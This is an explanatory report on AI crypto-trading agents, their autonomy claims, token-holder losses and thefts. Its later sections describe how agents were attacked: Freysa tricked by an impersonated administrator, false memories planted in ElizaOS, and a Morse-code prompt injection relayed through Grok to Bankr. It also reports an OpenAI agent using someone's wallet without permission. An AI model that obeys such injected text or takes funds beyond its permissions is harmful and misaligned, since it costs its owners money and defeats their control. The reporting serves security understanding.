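Ayrey has described Truth Terminal as a study of how ideas spread and of "the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation", in posts that Know Your Meme quotes. On this account, he had reason to supervise the model, because two unattended models had produced a religion and a third, trained partly on such material, had gathered a following for it. He told Agnew that the model's early messages to him were so personal and disturbing that he expected not to sleep for a week. He also said that it talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler", which is another reason to supervise a model with a wallet and an audience of a quarter of a million people.

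Ayrey thinks language models are unusually good at combining old ideas into new ones, and that the rules AI companies impose hide much of this ability. He also wants to make AI safer by filling the training data of later models with varied and hopeful stories, since whatever people publish about AI today becomes part of that data. He argues that a large and diverse population of well-meaning AIs would then make it harder for one bad actor to do great damage. His research group, Upward Spiral, aims to help communities train such models on their own stories and values.

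The evidence for this theory is thin. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal became sweeter and more generous in conversations at Upward Spiral, where it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. But a model can produce kind sentences without behaving reliably in other settings, and the people in these conversations were trying to bring out its better side. The experiment supports Ayrey's worry more than his remedy. One researcher with a bug in his code produced a character that moved markets, and most people who repeat the experiment will be less concerned about the consequences.

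Lazar gives a more modest defence. He thinks small, strange episodes can be a kind of inoculation, because they show which institutions need strengthening before more capable agents arrive. He also wanted the largely anonymous researchers around the project to publish their methods, so that others could tell real findings from showmanship.

### The foundation and legal personhood

In October 2024 Ayrey said he planned to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet. IQ.wiki describes a plan to move the wallets to legal entities such as trusts and a promise not to change the holdings until there was a transparent process for governing them. In January 2025, according to Pirate Wires, he set up a foundation that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. ChainCatcher, a crypto news service, says the foundation manages the project's intellectual property and wallet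 assets.

A foundation is normally a legal person in its own right, able to own money and sign contracts whatever its purpose, and people make its decisions. The arrangement therefore gives the model no rights of its own, although Pirate Wires calls it a step towards legal personhood. It could still matter a good deal to Ayrey and his custodians, since it may limit what they can do with the money.

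Around the time he announced the foundation, Ayrey also sold the project's Fartcoin privately. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens responsibly. The sale is hard to reconcile with MDZ's more recent claim that the AI earned $66 million and cannot spend a cent. MDZ also contradicts that claim itself by saying the bot paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator. The people who control the wallet can spend its contents, and the model has never been able to do so without them.

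The law currently treats an agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. Lazar asks whether that would still be sensible for an agent that had supported itself for years from its own resources, and whether someone could sue such an agent for defamation. Truth Terminal is a poor test case because there is an obvious person to sue.

In July 2026 the project was still running under human control. Solana Compass says a small council holds the wallet, and lists this concentration of control as a risk for anyone trading on the bot's posts. Upward Spiral's next project is Loria, an open-source tool for people and AI agents to talk in shared spaces. Loria is also meant to power a second version of the Infinite Backrooms.

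## Claimed and verified autonomy: ElizaOS and other token-funded agents

Ayrey said openly that he filtered Truth Terminal's posts, but outsiders know much less about later agents. From late 2024, a wave of crypto projects sold tokens linked to AI agents, and many presented the agents as traders that needed no human help. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) tried to find out in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* how many of these agents acted on their own. The researchers could often see what an agent's wallet had bought, but not who or what had decided to buy it.

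Their study concentrates on the two systems behind many of the best-known projects, ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol.

### One message through ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source agent framework. An operator first writes a character file, which sets the agent's backstory, style and the company or model family its language model comes from. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the framework's own paper, compares this to creating J.A.R.V.I.S., the computer assistant in the Iron Man films.

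Suppose a Discord user asks such an agent to swap some SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for a new memecoin. Before the request reaches the model, small programs called Providers collect information that might help it. The framework comes with three, which supply the time, facts from earlier conversation, and a boredom level for the agent, calculated from recent messages. A trading agent would also need Providers for its wallet balance and market prices. According to the documentation from elizaOS, the project that maintains the framework, the software runs the Providers in a set order and merges their results into one description of the situation.

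The model reads this description along with the message and picks an Action, a task that the agent can carry out. Each Action has a name, alternative names, and a check on whether it can run in the current situation. If the model outputs the alternative name "SWAP_TOKENS" or "TRADE_TOKENS", elizaOS still selects the Action "EXECUTE_SWAP". If the output is too garbled to read as a choice of Action, the Python version of elizaOS treats it as an ordinary chat reply.

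Once the model has chosen an action, ordinary code carries it out. In Gao and colleagues' example, the code for a swap looks up a trust score and stops if the score is below a minimum. A person sets that minimum in advance, so it can block a trade the model has chosen. The model also never handles the key that signs the trade. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a paper mainly about planting false memories in such agents, notes that ElizaOS keeps wallet keys and passwords in a separate part of the system.

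Finally, Evaluators review the exchange and save what may be useful later, such as the fact that this user likes memecoins. elizaOS's *System Architecture* lists four kinds of stored memory: messages, extracted facts, documents, and relationships between people or agents. A Provider can give the model some of this information the next time the user writes.

No step in this sequence requires a wallet. Operators add abilities through plugins, which are packages of Actions, Providers and Evaluators. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 in the public registry. Some connect the agent to social networks or to a model, others let it search the web or read PDFs, and some let it trade. The trading plugins are optional, and one sample agent in the elizaOS documentation has only the core functions, a Discord connection and web search. An agent that runs on ElizaOS therefore may or may not be able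 to trade. A person may or may not approve its actions, because the framework supports both automatic operation and a human in the loop.

### Virtuals Protocol and the price of a "sentient" agent

Virtuals Protocol offers a more complete service, mainly on the Base blockchain. In its agent framework, GAME, a high-level planner turns a goal into tasks and passes each task to a worker, a lower-level planner with a narrower job. The worker chooses functions to run. According to Virtuals' *GAME Python SDK Library*, a function can be any Python code, such as code that fetches data from a website and then posts a tweet.

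The company demonstrated the planner in a Wild West game on Roblox. One of the game's ten agents was Ignacio Morales, a raider whose goal was to cause maximum chaos and rob the rich. Virtuals' *GAME* describes how the planner received his personality, the state of the game, his previous actions and his long-term memory, and returned his next task.

Virtuals also gives each agent its own wallet, attached to an NFT, a unique blockchain token that the platform creates to serve as the agent's identity. Under the technical standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT controls the wallet, so a wallet in the agent's name can still have a human owner.

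An agent's creator can launch a token for it, which normally starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. This lets a new token trade before it has a market. In the version that Virtuals used during the boom, the pool started with one billion tokens and a pretend balance of 6,000 VIRTUAL, the platform's currency. The number of tokens multiplied by the number of VIRTUAL had to stay at six trillion. The price was the pool's VIRTUAL balance divided by its number of tokens.

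Suppose two people each spend 2,000 VIRTUAL, one after the other. The platform takes a 1% fee, so 1,980 VIRTUAL from each enters the pool.

| | VIRTUAL in pool | Tokens in pool | Tokens to the buyer | VIRTUAL per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 1,000 million | – | 6.0 |
| After the first buyer | 7,980 | 751.9 million | 248.1 million | 10.6 |
| After the second buyer | 9,960 | 602.4 million | 149.5 million | 16.5 |

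The second buyer gets about 40% fewer tokens for the same money. At the latest price, the first buyer's tokens are worth about 4,100 VIRTUAL, roughly double what they cost. But selling them all would push the price back down the curve and bring in only about 2,900 before fees. The first buyer's profit would come from the second buyer's money, whether or not the agent had done anything.

Pear by Virtuals, a third-party project page, reports the same figure, 24.8% of the supply, for a first purchase of 2,000 VIRTUAL, then worth about $3,000. According to the page, once the pool had taken in 42,000 VIRTUAL, or about $63,000, the token moved to ordinary exchanges and the agent "graduated" from a prototype to a "sentient" agent.

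"Sentient" thus meant that an agent's token had attracted enough money. According to VaderAI's *Graduation*, a page from one of the agent projects, the new status brought access to GAME and a listing on the main Virtuals website. A creator could also pay the whole amount in the first transaction. By Pear's figures, that creator would hold 87.4% of the tokens, and the agent would get the "sentient" label on its first day.

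In April 2025, Virtuals introduced a new way to launch tokens, called Genesis. According to the crypto investor DWF Labs, Genesis allocated tokens based on people's involvement in the platform instead of their speed or wealth. Coin Bureau, a crypto review site, still described the bonding curve as the standard launch method in October 2026. It also noted that an agent could now use the platform and do paid work without having a token.

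### ai16z

The best-known fund built on ElizaOS was ai16z, named in a play on Andreessen's firm, a16z. It was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared money through rules and votes on a blockchain. The term predates the current AI agents, and "autonomous" doesn't imply that an AI makes the decisions. People bought the ai16z token, and an agent was supposed to trade with the fund's treasury.

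Gao and colleagues date the framework's launch to July 2024. The framework became popular after ai16z appeared that October with a trading agent as its showpiece. The ai16z token's market value peaked at about $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025. The treasury peaked at about $23 million, less than a hundredth of that, and the token was one of its three largest holdings.

Later in January the project changed its name from ai16z to ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the venture firm. The new name was also confusing, because it covered both the fund and the software. Thousands of people could use the free framework, but their use of it would not show how well the fund's agent traded.

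Yu and colleagues report that the fund's treasury wallet had fallen to $138,957 on 30 November 2025, about 0.6% of the peak. Bad investments or transfers to other wallets could explain the drop, and the balance alone doesn't show which. These figures are almost a year old, so they don't show whether the fund still trades in late 2026. The framework has developed separately, and a later elizaOS README describes it as general software that works with any model and gets its abilities from plugins.

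### Ten projects out of 1,900

Yu, Zhao and Sui collected every project labelled as AI that met their date and trading criteria from two databases, one of crypto tokens and one of venture funding. This gave them about 1,900 projects with a token, most of which provided infrastructure such as computing power or data. They then kept only the projects that worked in decentralised finance (trading, lending and saving through blockchain programs instead of banks), existed mainly for investment, and claimed to use AI, which left 1,035.

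The researchers hand-picked ten of these for closer study, favouring the largest in each category while keeping a mix of strategies and funding methods. The results therefore show what prominent projects did, but can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole market.

| Project | What it does | Whose money | What outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | Trades | Buyers of its token | Public wallet |
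| Axelrod | Trades | Buyers of its token | Public wallet |
| Alpha Arena | Trades, as a live test of different models | Its own | Public wallet |
| AIXBT | Gives investment advice on social media | Buyers of its memecoin | Public wallet |
| Truth Terminal | Gives investment advice, on the study's reading | Private money and the GOAT memecoin | Posts or dashboards |
| Numerai Crypto | Simulates trades from crowd-sourced signals | Its token and its own funds | Posts or dashboards |
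| TrueNorth | Suggests trades for users to approve | Individual users | Very little |
| Surf | Suggests trades | Individual users | Very little |
| Giza | Moves users' money between sources of interest | Individual users | Very little |
| Axal | Moves users' money between sources of interest | Individual users | Very little |

The study counts three of the ten as actively trading with pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod and Alpha Arena. That count is slightly generous, because Alpha Arena traded its own money. The study also groups Truth Terminal with projects that raised money by launching a token. It fits poorly there, because a stranger launched the GOAT token and Truth Terminal produced much more comedy than investment advice.

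AIXBT's large following was a poor guide to its trading. In November 2025 it had 421,080 token holders, while the agent's own wallet contained $3,393. The small balance is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, because AIXBT mainly offered opinions, but people who bought its token were not buying a share in a busy trading operation.

### Why a public wallet does not identify the trader

Four of the ten projects had public wallets, so the researchers could look up their transactions. But they couldn't confirm for any of the four that a program had made the trades without a person signing them by hand.

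A blockchain's public record doesn't show whether an agent or a person made a trade. Each transaction carries a digital signature, a number that only someone with the wallet's key can produce. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the wallet, but they can't check whether the key was in an agent's settings or in a wallet app on somebody's phone. An operator can keep copies in both places and make every trade by hand.

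Access to the framework's code doesn't solve this. Anyone can read ElizaOS's source code, but an individual agent's plugins and settings are usually private. An outsider may know exactly how ElizaOS would make a swap without knowing whether it made a particular swap.

Trading patterns can suggest that a wallet is automated, but they don't establish that an AI agent chose the trades. A wallet that reacts to news within seconds at every hour of the day probably belongs to a program. But it might be a simple program that follows fixed rules, with a language model added to write cheerful posts about the results. Gao and colleagues say that rule-based systems can handle almost all of the routine tasks that crypto developers need.

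### What the developers admitted

The researchers also interviewed core contributors to both frameworks. The ElizaOS team said it had originally aimed to turn social media sentiment, blockchain data and private information into trading signals, especially for small memecoins. It conceded that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. The team now envisioned a "trust marketplace" in which people would contribute what they knew and agents would turn it into usable advice.

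The Virtuals team also acknowledged that most agents on its platform were basic API integrations, and that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". A basic integration might, for example, send a question to a model and post the answer on X. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. The team added that the successful agents had founders with trading experience and a public reputation to lose.

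These were targeted interviews with a few insiders, who had not examined thousands of agents one by one. Their remarks carry some weight all the same, because developers have little reason to run down products built on their own platforms. (The ElizaOS team did have some reason to stress the need for human insight, since its planned marketplace would depend on it.)

Other tests from the period support the remark about trading. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark called StockBench, in which most agents failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy over four months. ElizaOS was not especially strong at general tasks either. In its own paper, three ElizaOS agents voting on their answers scored 19.4% on GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and tool use, compared with 29% for GPT-4o in the same table. These results concern the models and software of 2024 and 2025, and better models may trade better.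 But they make it less likely that the boom of early 2025 included many skilled autonomous traders.

The study's abstract says that many of the sampled projects don't yet provide clear evidence of autonomous trading, but its conclusion goes further and says that most agents do not trade autonomously. The evidence better supports the abstract, because an agent may be autonomous even if its project can't prove it. After these interviews, though, anyone who claims that an agent is autonomous should have to prove it.

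### What would count as proof

Yu and colleagues want outsiders to be able to tell whether a transaction came from the agent's declared program, a human operator or some other process. Their suggestions include published settings, signed records of each step, logs that connect decisions to trades, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs.

A convincing arrangement would probably combine several of these. The operator would first publish the agent's program and settings, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The agent would then create its wallet key inside a trusted execution environment, so no person ever had a copy. For each trade, the hardware would certify which program ran, and outsiders could check that program against the published version. ElizaOS had a plugin for such hardware by January 2025, so developers had at least one of the necessary parts.

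Cryptographic proofs could serve some of the same purposes without special hardware. According to Allen and colleagues, such a proof shows that a program carried out a computation correctly, and checking it usually takes much less work than repeating the computation. Some kinds can also keep chosen details secret, such as a trader's strategy.

Both methods leave an important gap for language models, because a certificate can show that an output came from a particular program and input, but not whether an operator used that input to direct the agent. An operator could send the agent a private message telling it to buy a certain coin. The agent would then pick the swap Action and sign with a key that no human had seen. Every certificate would be valid even though a person had chosen the trade.

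Proof of autonomy would therefore need a record of all the model's input, including private messages, stored memories and changes to the character file. It would also have to cover the model's replies, which often come from another company's server, because the operator could otherwise replace a reply before it reached the certified program. Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles that can certify that data came from a named website, but not that the data is accurate or that someone other than the operator wrote it.

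Operators have a legitimate reason to resist such openness, since other traders who can predict an agent's next move can exploit it by buying just before it does. Publishing the records after a delay would remove much of that risk. It would be reasonable to ask this of any project that presents an autonomous trader as a reason to buy its token.

### The case for an early, open market

The builders defend themselves partly by saying that they supply tools and don't control what people make with them. In the interviews, both teams attributed each agent's success or failure to the expertise of the people behind it. Anyone can launch an agent on their systems, so these platforms will attract careless and opportunistic projects as well as good ones.

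The ElizaOS developers also never claimed that their framework was finished. In January 2025, at the height of the boom, Gao and colleagues described three stages for crypto agents. The first covers basics such as wallets, transfers and social media, and the last is an agent that plans and carries out its own work without human intervention. They placed their own framework between the first and second stages, and expected the final stage within years. One of their design principles was "Roughness is better". They had few engineers, so they preferred a simple, slightly incomplete system to a thorough one that was hard to maintain.

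Yu, Zhao and Sui themselves argue for patience. They interpret the results as signs of a first-generation market in which experiments arrived before standards, and they don't think the results show that the underlying model is flawed. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their interpretation deserves some caution, because people who invest in an industry prefer to think of its problems as early ones rather than fundamental ones. The factual findings, including a combined loss of $191.7 million for the holders of eleven agent tokens, are easier to trust because they are awkward for the industry.

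The defence works better for the free software than for the business around it. A framework's publisher can't be expected to inspect every agent, just as the makers of web software don't inspect every website. But the builders also benefited from the excitement. Gao and colleagues presented the combined market value of ElizaOS's partner projects, more than $20 billion, as a sign of growing confidence in the framework, though much of that value may have been unrelated to agents. Virtuals charged a fee on trades whether or not buyers made money, and itself awarded the title "sentient" for raising 42,000 VIRTUAL.

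The defence that the market is young can also be tested, because a young market should improve with age. Virtuals now has a system that lets agents hire each other and holds payment until the work has been delivered and evaluated. This is a real improvement for customers, who can judge a finished job without caring whether a person helped. It does much less for someone who buys a token because an AI is supposed to be doing the trading.

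## Financial harm: losses of token buyers and thefts from agents

People who bought agent tokens have lost far more money than thieves have taken from agents. Token buyers lost money because prices fell, often regardless of what the agent did. Thieves took money from agents by sending them misleading text or breaking into the systems around them.

The best evidence on token buyers comes from the other half of the study by Yu, Zhao and Sui. They used public records to estimate the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, including ai16z and Truth Terminal. At the end of February 2026, the holders were down $191.7 million in total, while the projects' own treasuries were up $34.3 million. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peak prices.

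The study leaves out agents on Virtuals, where people must buy the platform's VIRTUAL currency before any agent's token. The researchers therefore couldn't tell which agent a holder of VIRTUAL was investing in. Losses on Virtuals would add to the $191.7 million.

### How the study calculates a profit

The researchers had each wallet's end-of-day balances but not its individual trades, so they treated any rise as a purchase at that day's median price and any fall as a sale. They assumed that each wallet sold its oldest tokens first (first-in, first-out accounting).

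Suppose a wallet makes three trades in a token that now costs $0.50.

| Trade | Money | Profit under first-in, first-out |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 tokens at $1 | Pays $100 | – |
| Buys 100 tokens at $3 | Pays $300 | – |
| Sells 150 tokens at $2 | Receives $300 | 100 tokens from the first purchase gain $100, and 50 from the second lose $50 |

The wallet has made $50 on its sale. The 50 tokens it still holds cost $150 and are now worth $25, a paper loss of $125. Its net loss is $75.

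Suppose the second 100 tokens were an airdrop, a free handout that projects use for publicity. The balance rises by 100 either way, so the method still records a $300 purchase and a $75 loss. The owner actually paid $100, received $300 and still has tokens worth $25, a profit of $225.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell purchases from transfers, airdrops or newly created tokens. Transfers between two wallets in the study should roughly cancel out in the total, because one wallet's apparent sale is the other's apparent purchase at the same price, but newly created tokens don't cancel out. Someone who moves tokens between two of their own wallets can also appear as both a winner and a loser.

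### Where the $191.7 million comes from

The study gives the number of wallets and the average result for each project. Multiplying the two shows how much each project contributes to the headline figure.

| Project | Wallets | Mean result | Median result | Wallets × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | −$165.8M |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$874 | −$1.85 | −$23.7M |
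| ICM | 20,745 | −$723 | −$21.05 | −$15.0M |
| bAInance Labs | 6,920 | −$1,172 | −$0.24 | −$8.1M |
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | −$4.5M |
| Nuclease DAO | 440 | −$9,061 | −$10.07 | −$4.0M |
| Lola | 21,038 | −$141 | $0.00 | −$3.0M |
| kotopia | 3,344 | −$23 | $0.00 | −$0.1M |
| TOPKEK | 2,051 | −$28 | −$0.10 | −$0.1M |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | +$8.5M |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | +$24.2M |

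Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about $166 million, or 87%, of the net loss but only about 1% of the wallets. The other ten projects together lost about $26 million, or $28 per wallet.

A single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of Aiccelerate's loss. The study puts the peak value of all Aiccelerate tokens at $275 million, so losing that much on one purchase would have meant buying more than a fifth of them at the peak price. The published figures don't show whether the wallet's owner did that, lost the money over many trades, or received a large allocation from the project that the study's method counted as a purchase.

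The wallets with the largest losses in Truth Terminal, ai16z and Aiccelerate lost $229 million in total, more than the net loss of all 925,323 wallets. Some of these wallets may belong to exchanges, which hold tokens for many customers, so a customer's deposit would look like a purchase. One ai16z wallet made $158.2 million. Including or excluding a few wallets could therefore completely change the net loss.

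The abstract also reports that the top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. This means the top 1% of the 259,016 wallets that made a profit, or 2,590 wallets. They were about 0.3% of all wallets in the study, so gains were even more concentrated than the abstract suggests.

The same figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. The $191.7 million is the difference between these totals, so a 5% error in either would change it by more than $100 million.

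The study also gives two peaks for the holders' combined profit, $3.85 billion in one passage and $2.4 billion in another, and doesn't explain the difference. Both are paper profits calculated at the latest price.

The finding that prices fell still holds after these checks, because it doesn't depend on who bought what. The study compares the agent tokens with Solana's own currency, SOL. From peak to lowest point during the study period, SOL fell 54%, while an average agent token fell 93%.

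More people also probably lost money than made it. Losing wallets outnumber winning ones in all 11 projects and make up 62% of the total. Most of them lost little, however, since the median loss is less than $30 in every project. Wallets that received a few free tokens may pull the medians towards zero. The study is good evidence that there were many small losses and some very large ones, but it does not establish a reliable total.

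### How much of this the agents caused

The agents' trading can explain only a tiny part of the holders' losses, because the agents had so little money to trade with. Aiccelerate's treasury never held more than $171,956, about a thousandth of what its token holders apparently lost, and by the study's count the treasury made a profit.

The treasuries' gains were not simply the token holders' losses. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders made some, and at Zerebro both made money. A treasury mainly held other projects' tokens, while the holders owned the project's own token, so the values of their holdings could easily move in different directions.

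According to the abstract, the treasuries "retain" their gains, but this is doubtful for ai16z. The study counts ai16z's treasury as strongly profitable, although the wallet held less than $140,000 in November 2025. Moving tokens from a treasury to another wallet looks like a sale, so the $34.3 million may include unrealized profits.

The agents' publicity probably mattered more than their trading. Truth Terminal's posts attracted buyers to GOAT, for example, though a stranger had created the coin and Ayrey selected the posts. The study doesn't measure how many people bought a token because of what an agent wrote, and that effect would be hard to separate from promotion by founders and other holders.

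Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of gains and losses to a Ponzi or pyramid scheme, in which early participants profit from the money of later ones. They stress that they are not accusing anyone of fraud. People created the tokens, promoted them as bets on autonomous AI and sold them to one another, so they bear most of the responsibility for the losses, even where an agent generated the excitement.

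People can lose money to fake trading agents. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that posed as an AI trader and installed malware. The malware replaced the wallets in victims' browsers with fake copies that sent the wallet passwords to the attackers.

### The Freysa game

In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa gave it a wallet, instructed it never to send the money to anyone, and charged the public to try to talk it into paying out. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The last attempt won the whole prize of $47,316.05. The Decoder gives the prize as 13.19 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

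The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of the fees and the developer kept the rest. The Decoder states that the price reached the limit and that the average message cost $418.93, but neither fits that rate of increase. The 482nd message would have cost about $420, so $418.93 was probably the price near the end. Players would have paid about $53,000 in total, of which about $37,000 would have gone to the prize pool. A starting sum or a rise in the price of ether could account for the rest of the prize.

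The winner posed as an administrator and told the model that "approveTransfer", the function for paying money out, was for accepting money coming in. The winner then offered a $100 donation. The model called "approveTransfer" to accept it, and the function paid out the entire balance.

The model receives the operator's rules and a stranger's message as parts of the same text, so the message can change how the model interprets the rules. Under Freysa's instructions, no argument could justify sending the money. The winner got around this rule by changing how the model interpreted "sending". A more strongly worded instruction would probably have had the same weakness. A limit in the code, such as a list of approved recipients, would have blocked the payment however the model interpreted its instructions.

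Freysa did little harm because everyone who paid knew the aim was to trick the agent. The 194 players who lost had in effect bought lottery tickets whose odds depended on their skill.

### AIXBT and attacks around the model

An attacker stole ETH from AIXBT, the market commentator, on 18 March 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone fooled the model. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent sent the attacker about 55 ETH after two "malicious replies". AIXBT's pseudonymous maintainer, 0rxbt, instead blamed unauthorised access to the project's dashboard and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation".

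Both accounts could be true if the attacker used the dashboard to feed the replies to the agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls the theft a "command injection attack", a term that usually means making a computer run an attacker's commands. The maintainer had some reason to prefer the dashboard explanation, because a model that could be tricked would have reflected worse on a project known for its AI, but was also in the best position to know what happened. Nobody had published a detailed technical account when The Block reported the theft.

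The stolen money came from a wallet that AIXBT used to build model portfolios. The project's token fell by more than 21% that day, so its holders lost money too.

Attackers can also change a model's replies before they reach the agent. Many operators send their requests through routers, services that forward them to model companies, often at a lower price. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) describes an April 2026 study of 428 routers by University of California researchers. Nine inserted malicious code into the instructions they returned to the agent, and one took ETH from a researcher's wallet. A better model would not prevent this, because the agent would be following instructions the model didn't write.

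### Planting false memories

Experiments on ElizaOS led by researchers at Princeton University provide the clearest evidence that text alone can fool an agent with a wallet. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, they connected an agent to X and gave it a wallet. Someone then replied to the agent and asked it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent did so, first on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and then on the main network, where it sent about two dollars of real money.

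The researchers stopped this attack by putting markers around all outside text and telling the model to treat it as information, never as instructions.

The attack got past the defence by planting a false record in the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept its memories of all users and platforms in one database. On Discord, an attacker sent a message containing an invented exchange, formatted like the agent's own records, and a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When another user asked the agent on X to send some ETH, the model read the false record and sent the money to the attacker. This transfer was on the test network.

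The warning about outside text didn't help, because the false record now came from the agent's own history. The victim had done nothing wrong, and an operator who checked only the request on X would have seen an ordinary payment instruction from a legitimate user.

The researchers then built a test with more than 150 crypto tasks and over 500 attacks, and tried it on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the most advanced model, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The researchers inserted the false memories directly, so this rate doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them.

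Further training gave much better protection than warnings. The researchers trained a smaller open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of such attacks and of normal tasks. The training reduced the number of successful attacks from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two. However, the tasks required only a single step, and the attacks resembled the ones in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training would presumably try something else.

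The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but attacks still succeed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, including by poisoning an agent's memory.

A list of approved addresses would protect an agent even if its model relied on the false memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* describes this as impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. These drawbacks seem worth accepting when an agent holds other people's money.

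### Grok, Bankr and a message in Morse code

A larger theft in May 2026 exploited the trust between two AI systems. Bankr lets people trade crypto by writing to a bot in ordinary language. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, so Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had one.

On 4 May, an attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result, an instruction to Bankr's bot to transfer three billion DRB tokens. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000–200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* estimates that they were worth $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

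The attacker asked Grok to decode a message, a routine request for a chatbot, and so didn't need to persuade it to give anything away. The mistake was letting Bankr's bot treat Grok's public posts as payment instructions. Bankr had once blocked the bot from acting on Grok's replies for this reason. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the company failed to carry the block over to the latest version of its agent.

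The theft also depended on a Bankr membership token, an NFT that gave Grok's wallet wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave Grok the NFT, while The Insider says the attacker discovered it was already in the wallet. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so Grok apparently gained the ability to move money without xAI deciding that it should.

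On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

There is only poor evidence that the second theft exploited the same weakness as the first, although many reports say it did. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. However, his post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites the bot's own reply as the source of this explanation, and a language model can easily produce a plausible but false one. One of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his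 account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys in some other way. If so, this was an ordinary theft from a company and did not depend on its AI agent.

The AIXBT theft and the two Bankr thefts total about $740,000 at the highest estimates. By comparison, Bitcoinist puts two attacks on other crypto services in April 2026 at $280 million and $292 million. Thefts from agents have been small so far, probably because most agents have little money to steal.

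### Agents that move money nobody told them to

Agents can also lose money without an attacker. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Live Bitcoin News reports $250,000 for what seems to be the same transfer. Large memecoin holdings are hard to value, which may explain the difference.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case in which an agent took the funds itself. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a crypto trading app failed to get free tokens for testing the app on Sepolia, so it used somebody's funded wallet without permission to pay the fees. The tokens had little real value, and OpenAI had not released this agent to the public. But no attacker had told the model to use the wallet, so the decision was more clearly the model's own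 than in the thefts from AIXBT and Grok.

### Why the money is hard to get back

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm because it lacks a protection that banks provide. A bank can often stop or reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can freeze an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet or halt its payments. Wallet addresses also carry no names, so a victim may never learn who took the money.

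Smart contracts could make the harm last longer. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the operator shuts the agent down, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking money from new victims. A smart contract can also guarantee payment for a completed job, which might help an agent hire people who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

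They concede that there are exceptions. Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money can identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Ethereum's community has reversed a transaction at least once. The public record of payments can also help investigators find a thief.

The Grok theft supports both sides. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately, and nobody reversed the transfer. But observers traced the tokens to a second wallet with a readable name attached, and the attacker later returned about 80% of the money. It isn't clear whether being traced was the reason. Bankr said it would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community, which might let the attacker keep it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. After the second theft, Bankr promised to repay its users in full. A bank might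 do the same, but Bankr's users had to rely on the company's goodwill and ability to pay.

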